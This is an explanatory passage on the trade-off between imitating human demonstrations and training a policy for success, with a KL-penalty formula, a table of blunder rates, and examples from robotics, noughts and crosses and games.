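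### What training for success costs

Training for success changes which behaviour the policy aims to reproduce. A common compromise rewards success but penalises distance from the imitation policy. For a single decision, the best policy under this compromise is

π_new(a | h) ∝ π_human(a | h) × exp(A(h, a) / β)

Here π_human is the imitation policy, A is the advantage (how much better the action turns out than that policy's average), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows how often the policy would blunder on its second move if a blunder lowered the chance of winning by 30 percentage points compared with a clean move.

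| Policy | After an opening blunder | After a clean first move |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 18% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 14% | 8% |
| β = 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Most of the lock-in remains when the penalty is strong. With a weak penalty, the policy blunders less often than the recorded experts, even after an opening blunder. But a blunder still makes another about twice as likely, so the policy still makes the old inference to a small extent.

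Recent robot methods make this compromise in different ways. *BEE* (2026) builds on a method that keeps the new policy close to the actions proposed by a frozen imitation policy. *OGPO* (2026) lets the robot leave the demonstrated paths when this brings it closer to its goal, but still has it lightly imitate successful demonstrations to keep its movements feasible.

In noughts and crosses, even without being asked to win, the retrained model played better when moving first, so its ordinary play no longer matched the games it had first learned from. In a video game, a policy trained this way might be very consistent but unlike any person. It might recover from a fall instantly, without the hesitation that even good players show, and take routes that no player has ever taken.

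Whether this is a loss depends on what the policy is for. A robot that folds laundry doesn't need to fold like anyone in particular. A simulated beginner for testing a game's tutorial should keep making a beginner's mistakes, and training it to succeed would remove them. For an agent that should play well but still like a human, correction by human experts is the better choice, because the policy then learns what a good player would do after taking over a bad position. A developer who needs both prediction and performance can keep the original network for predicting people and train a copy to act.
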